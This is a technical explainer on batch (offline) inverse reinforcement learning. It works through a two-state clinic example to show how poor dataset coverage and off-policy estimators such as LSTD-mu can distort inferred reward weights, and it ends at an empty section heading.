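# Batch inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from fixed datasets with poor coverage

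## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from a fixed dataset?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the behaviour is already given, and the algorithm searches for a reward that would make it a sensible choice. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe using IRL to acquire a skill by example and to work out what a natural system is optimising. The person or system whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator, or expert.

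Many IRL methods let the learner try other behaviour, in the world or in a simulator. The batch setting, often called offline, does not allow this. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which presents a recent algorithm, defines the task as recovering a reward solely from a static dataset. Such datasets are common. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists workers' choices between job offers, customers' coupon use, physicians' treatment decisions and the flights of expert helicopter pilots. Each dataset contains states, actions and the states that followed, but no rewards.

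### Decisions and their values

Nearly all of this work describes behaviour as a Markov decision process. A state is the situation at one step, and an action is a choice available in that state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. For example, in a clinic where a patient is either unstable (state A) or stable (state B) and the clinician can treat or wait, the transition probabilities give the chance that each choice leaves the patient in A or B. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, such as "treat in A, wait in B". If the policy is random, π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s.

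The reward r(s, a) scores action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, by a further factor of γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for someone who starts in s and follows that policy. The Q-function gives the same sum for someone who first takes a particular action a and follows the policy afterwards:

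Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over the next states s′.

An optimal policy achieves the highest value of any policy, and in every state it reaches, it picks an action with the highest Q-value.

Q combines a reward, which reflects the demonstrator's preferences, with the transition probabilities of the world, and a recorded choice reflects only the combination. A clinician who treats every unstable patient may care a great deal about stability, or may expect that waiting would end badly. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that what an action implies about preferences depends on the demonstrator's model of how the world responds. A poor estimate of that model, made from data with limited coverage, can therefore compound the error in the reward.

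### Two models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from decisions requires an assumption about how the reward produced them. The stricter of the two common assumptions is that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Under this assumption, if the demonstrator chose action a in state s, Q(s, a) must be at least as large as Q(s, b) for every other action b. A reward fits the data if these inequalities hold for every recorded choice. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) builds its theory on this model.

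Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) noted in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when behaviour is imperfect, there is often no single reward that makes the recorded actions both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They expected noise in their own data, which were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in twelve weeks. Their maximum entropy model gives every route a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, so routes with equal reward are equally likely. Of all the distributions over routes that match the features of the demonstrated ones, this one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions.

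That version suits worlds in which actions have certain outcomes. Where chance plays a part, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend counting only the randomness in the choices themselves, because a model that also counts randomness in the outcomes leans towards risky actions. The demonstrator then maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions, and this leads to a softmax rule:

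π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), with the sum running over all actions b.

Q here includes the future bonuses, so the value of a state is log Σ exp Q(s, b) rather than the largest Q. With two actions, the demonstrator picks the better one about 73% of the time if their Q-values differ by 1, and about 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Errors that lose more value are therefore rarer, but the model gives every recorded action a nonzero probability.

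Econometricians had used the same formula for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their account the agent never errs and always picks the option with the highest payoff, but each payoff includes a random shock that only the agent can see. Kang proves that the two accounts imply identical choice probabilities once their scales match, so a log of states, actions and next states cannot be used to tell them apart. The difference matters in a clinic, where an unusual decision may be a lapse or may rest on something at the bedside that the record omits. The softmax formula fits both cases, provided the omitted reasons vary independently from one decision to the next, so it does not fit a reason that persists over a patient's whole stay.

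### Features and feature expectations

Large problems have too many states and actions to infer a separate reward for each combination. Many algorithms therefore describe each state-action pair by a short list of features, φ(s, a), and assume a linear reward, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where the weights w set how much each feature counts. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving, where the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could confidently specify the weights.

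The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sum of each feature when someone follows it:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ].

Because the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every choice of weights, including the unknown true one. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm relies on this fact and adjusts the reward until it finds a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's feature expectations are easy to estimate by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over the trajectories.

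Features also let the inferred reward apply to states outside the data. One of Abbeel and Ng's tests used a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks with one feature each, so a single weight set the reward for 256 cells, whether or not the demonstrator had visited them all. A linear reward does not extend knowledge of the transitions in the same way, because a cell's reward does not show where an untried action leads.

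### Why a reward and not a copied policy

Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator, is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning. It is ordinary supervised learning that predicts the action from the state, and it needs neither values nor transition probabilities. One reason to infer a reward instead is to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, hope to learn what experts wish to achieve and not merely what they are reacting to. A cloned policy for the clinic would contain the entry "treat in A", but it would not show how many doses the clinician thinks a stable day is worth.

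The other reason to infer a reward is that it can transfer to new conditions. Abbeel and Ng point out that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Traffic differs on every trip, so replaying an expert's trajectory on the motorway would not work. If the clinic switches to a slower drug, the old policy may be wrong, but the old reward can be combined with the new transition probabilities to compute a new policy.

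Both purposes require more of the reward than imitation does. Abbeel and Ng guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, but they state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. That is acceptable to someone who only wants a competent driver, but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what clinicians value or plans to use the reward under new conditions. Gleave and Toyer note that rewards which all agree with the demonstrations can still imply different actions in states that the demonstrations never show. New conditions are likely to lead to such states.

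### Support and coverage

The terms "support" and "coverage" describe what a dataset leaves out. Lazzati and colleagues define the support of a policy as the set of states or state-action pairs that it reaches with probability above zero. A pair is either in the support or not, whereas coverage varies by degree, depending on how much of the state-action space the data contain and how densely.

A standard measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, which Che (2025) explains for offline reinforcement learning in *A Tutorial*. It compares the probability that some policy of interest visits a state-action pair with that pair's share of the data, and is the largest such ratio over all pairs. If a policy spends a tenth of its steps on a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data, the ratio is 100, and the dataset needs to be correspondingly larger. If the pair never occurs in the data,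 the ratio is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an offline learner's coverage depends on whoever produced the data, and the learner cannot improve it.

Whether a dataset has enough coverage depends on which policies it must cover. Demonstrations cover the demonstrator's own policy almost by definition, though perhaps thinly. Covering every policy can require data on almost every state-action pair, as in Che's example of Go, where some policy can reach almost any pair. Apprenticeship-style IRL algorithms need coverage somewhere between these two, because they compare the demonstrator with candidate policies, which may do things the demonstrator never did.

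### Three kinds of batch data

In the narrowest case, which Lee and colleagues call "truly batch", the dataset contains only demonstrations. In their tests on three standard control tasks, they trained an expert in a simulator, recorded between 1 and 1,000 episodes of its behaviour, and then stopped using the simulator. They expect such data to cover only a narrow part of the state-action space. If the demonstrator never takes an action in a given state, the dataset has no example of it.

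The taxi study used a fixed log, but it was not a batch problem in this strict sense. Although Ziebart and colleagues collected no new trips while fitting their model, they had a map of the road network, with more than 300,000 segments, that showed where each turn would lead even if no driver had taken it. Hospital records do not show what would have happened under treatments that doctors did not choose.

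A second possibility is to add records of more varied behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues assume one dataset from the expert and another from a behavioural policy. In every state the expert visits, this policy sometimes takes the expert's action and may also take others. The expert's records show which actions the expert chooses, and the additional records show the results of actions, including ones the expert avoids. In the clinic example, these could be files from another hospital where some doctors wait.

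The extra records need not come from skilled people, but variety matters. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines a limited amount of expert data with lower-quality but more diverse data to reduce the error of a learned reward in places the demonstrations do not cover, called reward extrapolation error. The experiments in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added both random and medium-quality behaviour from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and performance was worse when the additional data came from only one of these sources.

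The third arrangement pairs the demonstrations with a learned model of the transitions. Zeng and colleagues first fit this model to recorded triples of state, action and next state. They then search for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable, where the policy is optimized inside the model with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Yue and colleagues add a learned model to their two datasets, so the arrangements can overlap.

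A learned model can make predictions for states and actions that are missing from the dataset it was trained on, but it adds no observations. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trained seven neural networks on the available transitions, kept five based on their validation errors, and drew one of the five at random for each simulated step. This validation can identify networks that predict recorded transitions badly, but it cannot check their predictions for actions that nobody took.

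### A clinic with a missing record

In every record from the small clinic, the patient starts out unstable, in state A. The clinician treats, the patient moves to state B, and from then on the clinician waits and the patient stays in B. The data therefore contain only two kinds of entry: treating in A and waiting in B.

The two features are "stable", which equals 1 when the patient is in B at the start of the step, and "drug given", which equals 1 when the clinician treats. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward, which is hidden from the learner, is 2 for each stable step and minus 1 for each dose.

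Nobody has seen what happens when a clinician waits while a patient is in state A. In world 1 the patient stays in A, while in world 2 the patient recovers without treatment and moves to B. Nobody has seen treatment in B either, but in both worlds a treated patient stays in B.

| Choice | Features (stable, drug given) | True reward | In the data? | Next state in world 1 | Next state in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
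| Treat in A | (0, 1) | −1 | Yes | B | B |
| Wait in A | (0, 0) | 0 | No | A | B |
| Treat in B | (1, 1) | 1 | No | B | B |
| Wait in B | (1, 0) | 2 | Yes | B | B |

The features of the two recorded choices, (0, 1) and (1, 0), span both dimensions. Che calls this feature coverage and notes that it is sufficient in supervised learning, provided the features can represent the target. The immediate reward for waiting in A is 0 under any weights, because both features are 0 there, but the patient's next state is unknown.

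## Why does feature matching need off-policy estimates?

Apprenticeship learning infers a reward by comparing the demonstrator's feature expectations with those of candidate policies. A learner that has only a fixed dataset can't run each candidate policy in a simulator and add up the features, so it has to estimate those expectations from data collected under a different policy.

### The apprenticeship learning loop

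Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the whole decision process except the reward, and that it can compute the optimal policy for any reward. Their algorithm is as follows, where μₑ denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations.

1. Pick any policy as the first candidate and compute its feature expectations, μ₀.
2. Among all weight vectors w of length at most 1, find the one that gives the demonstrator the largest lead over its closest rival. The lead over candidate j is w · (μₑ − μⱼ), and the smallest of these leads is the margin t.
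3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s, a) and add it to the candidates.
5. Compute the new candidate's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

Step 2 computes the reward in the same way that a support vector machine finds the widest gap between two groups of points, in this case μₑ alone and the candidates. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from every strategy found so far. Step 4 then finds the policy that scores highest on this classifier. If that policy scores higher than the expert, the next set of weights must separate it from the expert too.

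The loop takes on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds, where k is the number of features, and returns a list of policies. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, and some mixture always comes within ε of μₑ.

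Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler projection version, which keeps a running average μ̄ of the candidates' feature expectations and sets w = μₑ − μ̄. Both versions compute the weights from differences between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the candidates'. If a feature never appears in the demonstrations, its entry in μₑ is 0, and its weight comes entirely from the candidates.

In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane for the full two minutes, and the learned weights were −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left. The demonstrator never used either side lane, so the difference between the weights must come from how much time the candidate policies spent in each. Abbeel and Ng could measure that time in their driving simulator.

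### Why close features give close values

The algorithm rests on a short proof. Suppose the true reward is w* · φ(s, a), with w* of length at most 1, and suppose the feature expectations of some policy π lie within ε of the demonstrator's. The values of the two policies are w* · μ(π) and w* · μₑ, so

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μₑ| = |w* · (μ(π) − μₑ)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μₑ‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the absolute weights to 1, which also keeps the length below 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) assumes the limit on the length directly.

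The bound holds for every admissible w*. Conversely, if μ(π) is far from μₑ, weights of length 1 that point along the difference produce a gap in value equal to that distance. With a single candidate, step 2 finds these weights.

The guarantee weakens if part of the true reward lies outside the features, because the policy can then fall short of the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the largest part left out. Syed and Schapire also point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the bound has two sides, so the learner can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

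For batch data, the more serious limit is that the bound applies to the candidate policy's true feature expectations, μ(π), which the learner must estimate. If the estimate is within ε of μₑ but differs from μ(π) by a vector δ, the true distance from μₑ can be as large as ε + ‖δ‖.

### Recorded behaviour and hypothetical behaviour

Feature matching estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the data. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/q) trajectories, where k is the number of features and γ the discount factor, are enough for a performance gap of at most ε, with failure probability at most q. With two features, a discount factor of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 7,000 trajectories. This is a worst-case figure, but in their grid experiments a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert's performance.

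Computing this average requires no transition model, because the recorded trajectories already contain the consequences of the demonstrator's actions. The average can also be computed from single steps. Kang treats the dataset as independent draws from the demonstrator's discounted visits to state-action pairs, so μₑ is the average feature vector divided by 1 − γ. In the clinic, half of the discounted visits are to treating in A and half to waiting in B, so the average feature vector is (0.5, 0.5). Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.5 gives μₑ = (1, 1).

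A fixed dataset contains no trajectories from the candidate policies. Abbeel and Ng computed the candidates' feature expectations from the known decision process or from simulated runs, called rollouts, and they note that they did not rely on the demonstrations to learn the transition probabilities. Their theorem about the number of trajectories therefore covers only the estimate of the expert's feature expectations, while a batch learner must also estimate the candidates'. *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* states that the simulation approach needs full trajectories from the expert and at least a generative model for the candidate policies.

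Keeping the recorded states and replacing the recorded actions with the candidate's does not give the candidate's feature expectations. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, write out this average and mark it as not equal to them. In the clinic example, the recorded states are A, B, B, B and so on. If "always wait" replaces the clinician's actions, the features are (0, 0), then (1, 0) at every later step, and the discounted sum is (1, 0). The correct answer in world 1, where untreated patients stay unstable, is (0, 0), because the recoveries in the recorded states came from treatment, not waiting.

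The learner therefore has to do off-policy estimation, which means estimating what would happen under one policy from data collected under another. Feature expectations obey a recursion for each state and action:

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) μ(s′, a′), with the sums running over next states s′ and next actions a′.

Feature expectations satisfy the same equation as a Q-function, with a feature in place of the reward, so a method that estimates Q-values from old data can also estimate feature expectations. LSTD-mu does this with a linear model, and Lee and colleagues do it with a deep successor feature network. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) object that apprenticeship learning adapted this way relies heavily on off-policy evaluation or an estimated model, and can be indirect and inefficient. They aim to learn a policy from the demonstrations, but inferring what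 the demonstrator values by feature matching still requires comparing the demonstrator's feature expectations with those of other policies.

### The same need in maximum-entropy methods

Maximum-entropy IRL has no margin and no list of candidates. It raises the probability of the demonstrations by adjusting the weights in small steps, and the direction of each step is

μₑ − μ(π_w),

where π_w is the softmax policy for the current weights. Gleave and Toyer derive this gradient in two ways, from the requirement that features match and from maximum likelihood. They take the demonstrator's term directly from the trajectories. For the other term they solve for the softmax policy and roll it forward through the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues did the same for taxi routes with a forward pass over their road map.

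In the clinic example, if both weights start at zero, the softmax policy treats or waits with equal probability at every step. In world 1, the chance that the patient is still unstable halves at each step, and the policy's feature expectations are (2/3, 1). The gradient is (1/3, 0), so the first update raises the weight on stability. In world 2, every patient is stable from the second step onwards, the feature expectations are (1, 1), and the gradient is zero. Fitting stops immediately with a reward of zero everywhere, because a policy that treats at random has the same feature expectations as a clinician who treats once and then always waits.

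Newer algorithms have the same problem. Lee and colleagues note that adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish expert from learner, also needs rollouts. *BiCQL-ML* drops explicit policy optimisation and adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions likely under the current Q-values. However, the softmax rule divides by a sum over all actions, so the probability of treating in A depends on the Q-value of waiting in A, and no record shows where waiting leads.

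### Two worlds and two sets of weights

We can also run the full apprenticeship loop by hand on the clinic example. For convenience, in step 2 we instead find the shortest weight vector that gives the demonstrator a lead of at least 1 over every candidate. This vector points in the same direction as Abbeel and Ng's and differs only in length. Let w₁ be the weight on "stable" and w₂ the weight on "drug given", and let the first candidate be "always wait".

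In world 1, "always wait" has feature expectations (0, 0). The demonstrator's lead is w₁ + w₂, and the shortest weight vector that makes it 1 is (0.5, 0.5). In world 2, the same policy has feature expectations (1, 0) because the patient recovers anyway. The lead is now w₂, and the weights are (0, 1). The records are identical in both worlds, but the clinician seems to like stability and drugs equally in world 1 and to care only about giving drugs in world 2.

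Both answers have the wrong sign for the drug, whose true weight is −1, because the demonstrator gave one dose and the only policy used for comparison gave none. A second round can correct the mistake. The best policy under either set of weights treats at every step, and its feature expectations are (0, 1) + 0.5(1, 1) + 0.25(1, 1) + … = (1, 2). The demonstrator's value minus that of "always treat" is −w₂, so the drug weight must now be −1 or lower.

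In world 1, the margin rule picks the weights (2, −1) from those that satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₂ ≥ 1. The clinician's policy is optimal for these weights, so the loop ends. The weights also happen to equal the true reward, but the clinician's policy is optimal in world 1 for any weights with w₂ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≥ −w₂.

In world 2 the conditions are w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₂ ≥ 1, which no weights satisfy. The recorded treatment can tie with both candidates only if w₂ = 0, and then every policy earns the same, because no choice affects whether the patient is stable. A clinician with the true preferences would be making a mistake in world 2, because "always wait" earns 2 under the true reward and the recorded treatment earns 1.

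In world 2, Abbeel and Ng's original form of step 2 finds a margin of zero and stops without breaking down, because (1, 1) is halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 2). For each patient, the matching policy chooses with equal probability to treat at every step or never to treat. Its feature expectations equal the clinician's, although no patient receives the clinician's course of treatment.

The dataset supports none of these corrections. The feature expectations of "always wait" depend on what follows waiting in A, and those of "always treat" depend on what follows treatment in B, but the records contain neither state-action pair. The drug weight changed sign in world 1 only because the calculation assumed that a stable patient who gets the drug stays stable.

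### How an error moves the weights

Suppose there is only one candidate and μ₀ is estimated as μ₀ + δ. The learner then computes the contrast as d − δ instead of its true value, d = μₑ − μ₀. In the projection version, the weights equal the contrast, so they also shift by −δ. Overestimating how much of a feature the candidate would produce therefore lowers that feature's weight in the reward, and underestimating it raises the weight.

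How far an error δ in the contrast d can rotate the weights depends on the error's size relative to the contrast. If δ is shorter than d, the rotation is at most the angle whose sine is ‖δ‖/‖d‖. If δ is longer, the weights can point in any direction, including the opposite one. Mistaking world 1 for world 2 causes an error of (1, 0) in a contrast of (1, 1). The ratio is 0.71, so the largest possible rotation is 45 degrees, which is the angle between the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

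Intermediate errors can be more misleading than this extreme one because the loop still finishes normally. Suppose the learner assumes that an untreated patient recovers with probability p at each step, where p = 0 is world 1 and p = 1 is world 2. The estimated feature expectations of "always wait" are then (2p/(1 + p), 0). Two rounds of the loop produce the following weights.

| Assumed recovery probability p | "Always wait" | Weights after round 1 | Weights after round 2 |
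|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (world 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) |
| 1/3 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | (4, −1) |
| 1/2 | (0.67, 0) | (0.3, 0.9) | (6, −1) |
| 1 (world 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none |

For p < 1, the final weights are (2(1 + p)/(1 − p), −1). A stable day appears to be worth two, four or six doses to the clinician, depending on the assumed recovery rate p, which nobody observed. Under each assumed p, the optimal policy for the resulting reward reproduces every recorded decision.

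The formula for the angle also suggests that errors become more harmful as the loop succeeds, since the contrast shrinks as candidates approach the demonstrator. But a candidate that behaves like the demonstrator visits states that the data cover, so its estimate should be better. Lee and colleagues rely on this when they start the loop from a policy that already imitates the demonstrator. Bica and colleagues describe a cold-start problem, in which off-policy evaluations are heavily biased unless the first candidate is already close to the demonstrator.

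A good first candidate does not remove this tension, because the information about preferences comes from policies that differ from the demonstrator's, which the data cover worst. If the first candidate copied the demonstrator perfectly, d would be zero, every set of weights would give the same margin, and the loop would stop without having learned a reward.

### How the next candidate inherits the error

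Step 4 passes the error on. Let w be the weights that correct estimates would have produced and w′ the weights actually used, and let π and π′ be the optimal policies for them. Since π′ is at least as good as π under w′, w′ · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) cannot be positive. Subtracting it from the loss under w can therefore only increase the total, so

w · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≤ (w − w′) · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≤ ‖w − w′‖ √k/(1 − γ).

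The last factor is the largest possible distance between two sets of feature expectations when each feature lies between 0 and 1. A small error in the weights therefore lowers the value under w only slightly, provided the learner solves for the optimal policy with the right transitions. A batch learner has to estimate the transitions too, so step 4 adds more error.

The inequality does not limit how much the behaviour changes. In the clinic, if the weight on the drug moves from just below zero to just above it, the best policy for a stable patient switches from never treating to treating at every step, and the drug's feature expectation jumps from 1 to 2. The new candidate policy may lie well outside the data, but its feature expectations still have to come from the same estimator, and that estimate stays in the list of rivals for every later round.

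Syed and Schapire prove that errors in estimated feature expectations need not accumulate without limit. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the reward weights and the other picks a policy. Each round repeats two compute-intensive steps, solving for a policy and then computing its feature expectations. If every estimated feature expectation is within ε_F of the truth, the error adds 2ε_F to the bound on the final performance gap. More rounds and more demonstrations shrink other terms in the bound but do not change this one.

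That result is reassuring when ε_F is small, but we can't assume that it is when coverage is poor. For "always wait", mistaking world 1 for world 2 makes ε_F equal to 1 and the allowance for error equal to 2. No policy in the clinic can accumulate more than 2 of either feature, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. It also covers only the policy's performance, not the weights.

Rollouts would reveal such a mistake, because each new candidate would be tested in the real environment before the next update. Lee and colleagues warn that the batch loop has no ground truth to correct it and may diverge. They run it for at most ten rounds and stop earlier if validation accuracy for predicting the expert's actions changes by less than 5% between rounds.

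The loop can also stop too soon, because the margin in step 3 is an estimate. Suppose that world 1 is real and the learner assumes world 2. The loop stops at the coin-toss policy with an estimated margin of zero, which looks like a perfect match. In world 1, though, that policy leaves half of the patients unstable forever and gives the other half a dose at every step. Its true feature expectations are (0.5, 1), and it earns 0 under the true reward, while the clinician earns 1.

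## How do off-policy estimators fail under poor coverage?

A batch learner can estimate a candidate policy's feature expectations by solving a linear system, reweighting recorded trajectories, training a neural network on its own predictions, or simulating the policy in a learned model. All of these methods can return an estimate even when the dataset contains nothing about the policy's choices. The estimate then comes from the method's defaults, which go on to influence the reward weights.

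### LSTD-mu and its linear system

*Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* introduced LSTD-mu, which applies least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), a standard method for estimating Q-values, to each feature in turn.

LSTD-mu describes each state-action pair by a list of basis functions, ψ(s, a), which may differ from the reward features φ(s, a). It assumes that μ(s, a) = Ξᵀψ(s, a), where Ξ is a matrix of unknown parameters. The recursion for feature expectations should then hold on the logged transitions. For a transition from (s, a) to s′, its two sides differ by

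φ(s, a) + γ Ξᵀψ(s′, π(s′)) − Ξᵀψ(s, a),

where π(s′) is the action that the candidate, here a deterministic policy, would take in s′. Chance affects which s′ occurs, so single differences are not zero even for the right Ξ. LSTD-mu therefore multiplies each difference by ψ(s, a), averages over the dataset and sets the average to zero. Rearranging gives a linear system:

The matrix Ξ satisfies M Ξ = c, where M is the average of ψ(s, a) [ψ(s, a) − γ ψ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ and c is the average of ψ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ.

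If M is invertible, the solution is Ξ = M⁻¹c, and the candidate's feature expectations are the average of Ξᵀψ(s₀, π(s₀)) over the initial states. All the features share M, so it only has to be inverted once.

The averages are taken over the logged pairs, so a pair that rarely occurs in the data has little influence on the fit, even if the candidate would visit it often. Geist and Scherrer (2013), in *Off-policy Learning with Eligibility Traces*, consider reweighting the data to match the candidate's visits, but they point out that the distribution of those visits is unknown and probably as hard to estimate as the values.

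### When the linear system breaks down

*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) works out when LSTD succeeds, assuming realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true values exactly. Let Σ be the average of ψ(s, a)ψ(s, a)ᵀ and Σ′ the average of ψ(s, a)ψ(s′, π(s′))ᵀ, so that M = Σ − γΣ′. LSTD works if both Σ and I − γΣ⁻¹Σ′ have full rank, where I is the identity matrix. Σ has full rank when the logged basis vectors span the whole space. The second condition also depends on the candidate, because Σ′ includes its next actions, π(s′).

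If the second condition fails, LSTD and a broad class of other linear estimators fail too, even with infinite data. If it barely holds, the matrix is ill-conditioned, so small sampling errors can become large errors in the estimate. Perdomo and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the inverse square of the smallest singular value of a rescaled version of I − γΣ⁻¹Σ′.

The clinic example shows that the first condition does not guarantee the second. Suppose the basis functions are the reward features, "stable" and "drug given". The two logged pairs have basis vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), which span the space. For "always wait", M is invertible, and the calculation gives an estimate of (0, 0) from state A with no sign of a problem. This estimate is correct in world 1, where untreated patients stay unstable, but wrong in world 2, where they recover and the correct answer is (1, 0).

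For "always treat" the same data and basis functions produce a singular matrix. If θₛ and θ_d are the parameters for "stable" and "drug given", the equations are

½(θₛ − θ_d) = (1, 0) and ½(θ_d − θₛ) = (0, 1).

The two equations have no solution, because their left-hand sides are negatives of each other and their right-hand sides are not. Software often uses the pseudo-inverse instead, which returns the shortest of the parameter vectors that come closest to solving the system. The estimate is then (−0.5, 0.5), which includes a negative amount of stability, while the true value is (1, 2).

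Fitted Q-iteration, another common method, starts from a guess and repeatedly regresses the right-hand side of the recursion on the basis functions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it needs a stricter condition than LSTD does, because each round multiplies earlier errors by γΣ⁻¹Σ′. For "always treat" in the clinic, the estimate never converges. Starting from zero, it reaches (5, 6) after 11 rounds and (50, 51) after 101.

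Both failures are due partly to poor coverage and partly to the two basis functions, which can't represent the true values of "always treat". But a learner with only the two logged pairs can't tell that the basis functions are inadequate.

### Three parameterisations of the clinic

More flexible basis functions avoid this contradiction, but they leave some parameters undetermined. The most flexible choice gives each of the four state-action pairs its own parameters. The rows of M for waiting in A and treating in B are then zero, because neither pair occurs in the data. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of M, known as a ridge penalty. This sets the estimate for any unlogged pair to zero, so the estimate for "always wait" from A is (0, 0).

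A second choice adds a contribution for the state, u_A or u_B, to a contribution v for treating. Under "always wait", the logged transitions require u_B = (2, 0) and u_A + v = (1, 1). The value of waiting in A is u_A, but the data determine only u_A + v. The minimum-norm solution, which keeps the parameters as small as possible, splits this sum equally, so u_A = (0.5, 0.5).

This estimate is wrong in both worlds. It assigns half a discounted dose to a policy that never gives the drug, because the state parameter includes half of the value of treating in A and the estimator applies that value to patients who receive no treatment.

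A third choice adds a parameter for waiting. The model can represent the same functions as before, but the minimum-norm rule now also splits (2, 0) between state B and waiting, so the estimate for "always wait" becomes (1.5, 0.5). This is also impossible in both worlds, because a patient who starts out unstable can't accumulate more than 1 of "stable".

The table shows the results of using these estimates in the same two rounds of the apprenticeship loop as before, with "always wait" as the first candidate and "always treat" as the second.

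| Source of the estimates | "Always wait" | "Always treat" | Weights after round 1 | Weights after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values, world 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Correct values, world 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | none |
| One parameter per pair, ridge | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| One per state and one for treating, minimum norm | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
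| One per state and one per action, minimum norm | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The true weights are (2, −1), and the demonstrations are identical in every row. In the last three rows, the clinician seems to be indifferent to doses, to value them as much as stability, and to value them three times as much as stability, respectively. After the first round of the last version, the clinician even seems to dislike stable patients.

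All three versions estimate "always treat" as (0, 1), which counts the first dose but omits the later doses and the treated patient's stability. Comparing the demonstrator with this policy should teach the learner that extra doses reduce the reward. Instead, the demonstrator seems to differ from the policy only in having stable patients, so the comparison raises the weight on stability and leaves the drug weight at zero or above.

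In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues avoid candidate policies by training a classifier to pick the demonstrator's action. The classifier scores each action by w · μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) now describes taking action a once and then following the demonstrator. It therefore needs estimates of μ(s, a) for actions the demonstrator did not take, and Klein and colleagues see "little hope" of getting accurate ones from the demonstrator's transitions alone. They offer a heuristic that treats any other action as delaying the demonstrator's action by one step.

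In the clinic, the heuristic gives waiting once in A a value of half of (1, 1), or (0.5, 0.5). This is correct in world 1, but in world 2 waiting once lets the patient recover, so the correct value is (1, 0). Using the heuristic therefore amounts to assuming that waiting achieves nothing.

### How much coverage one candidate needs

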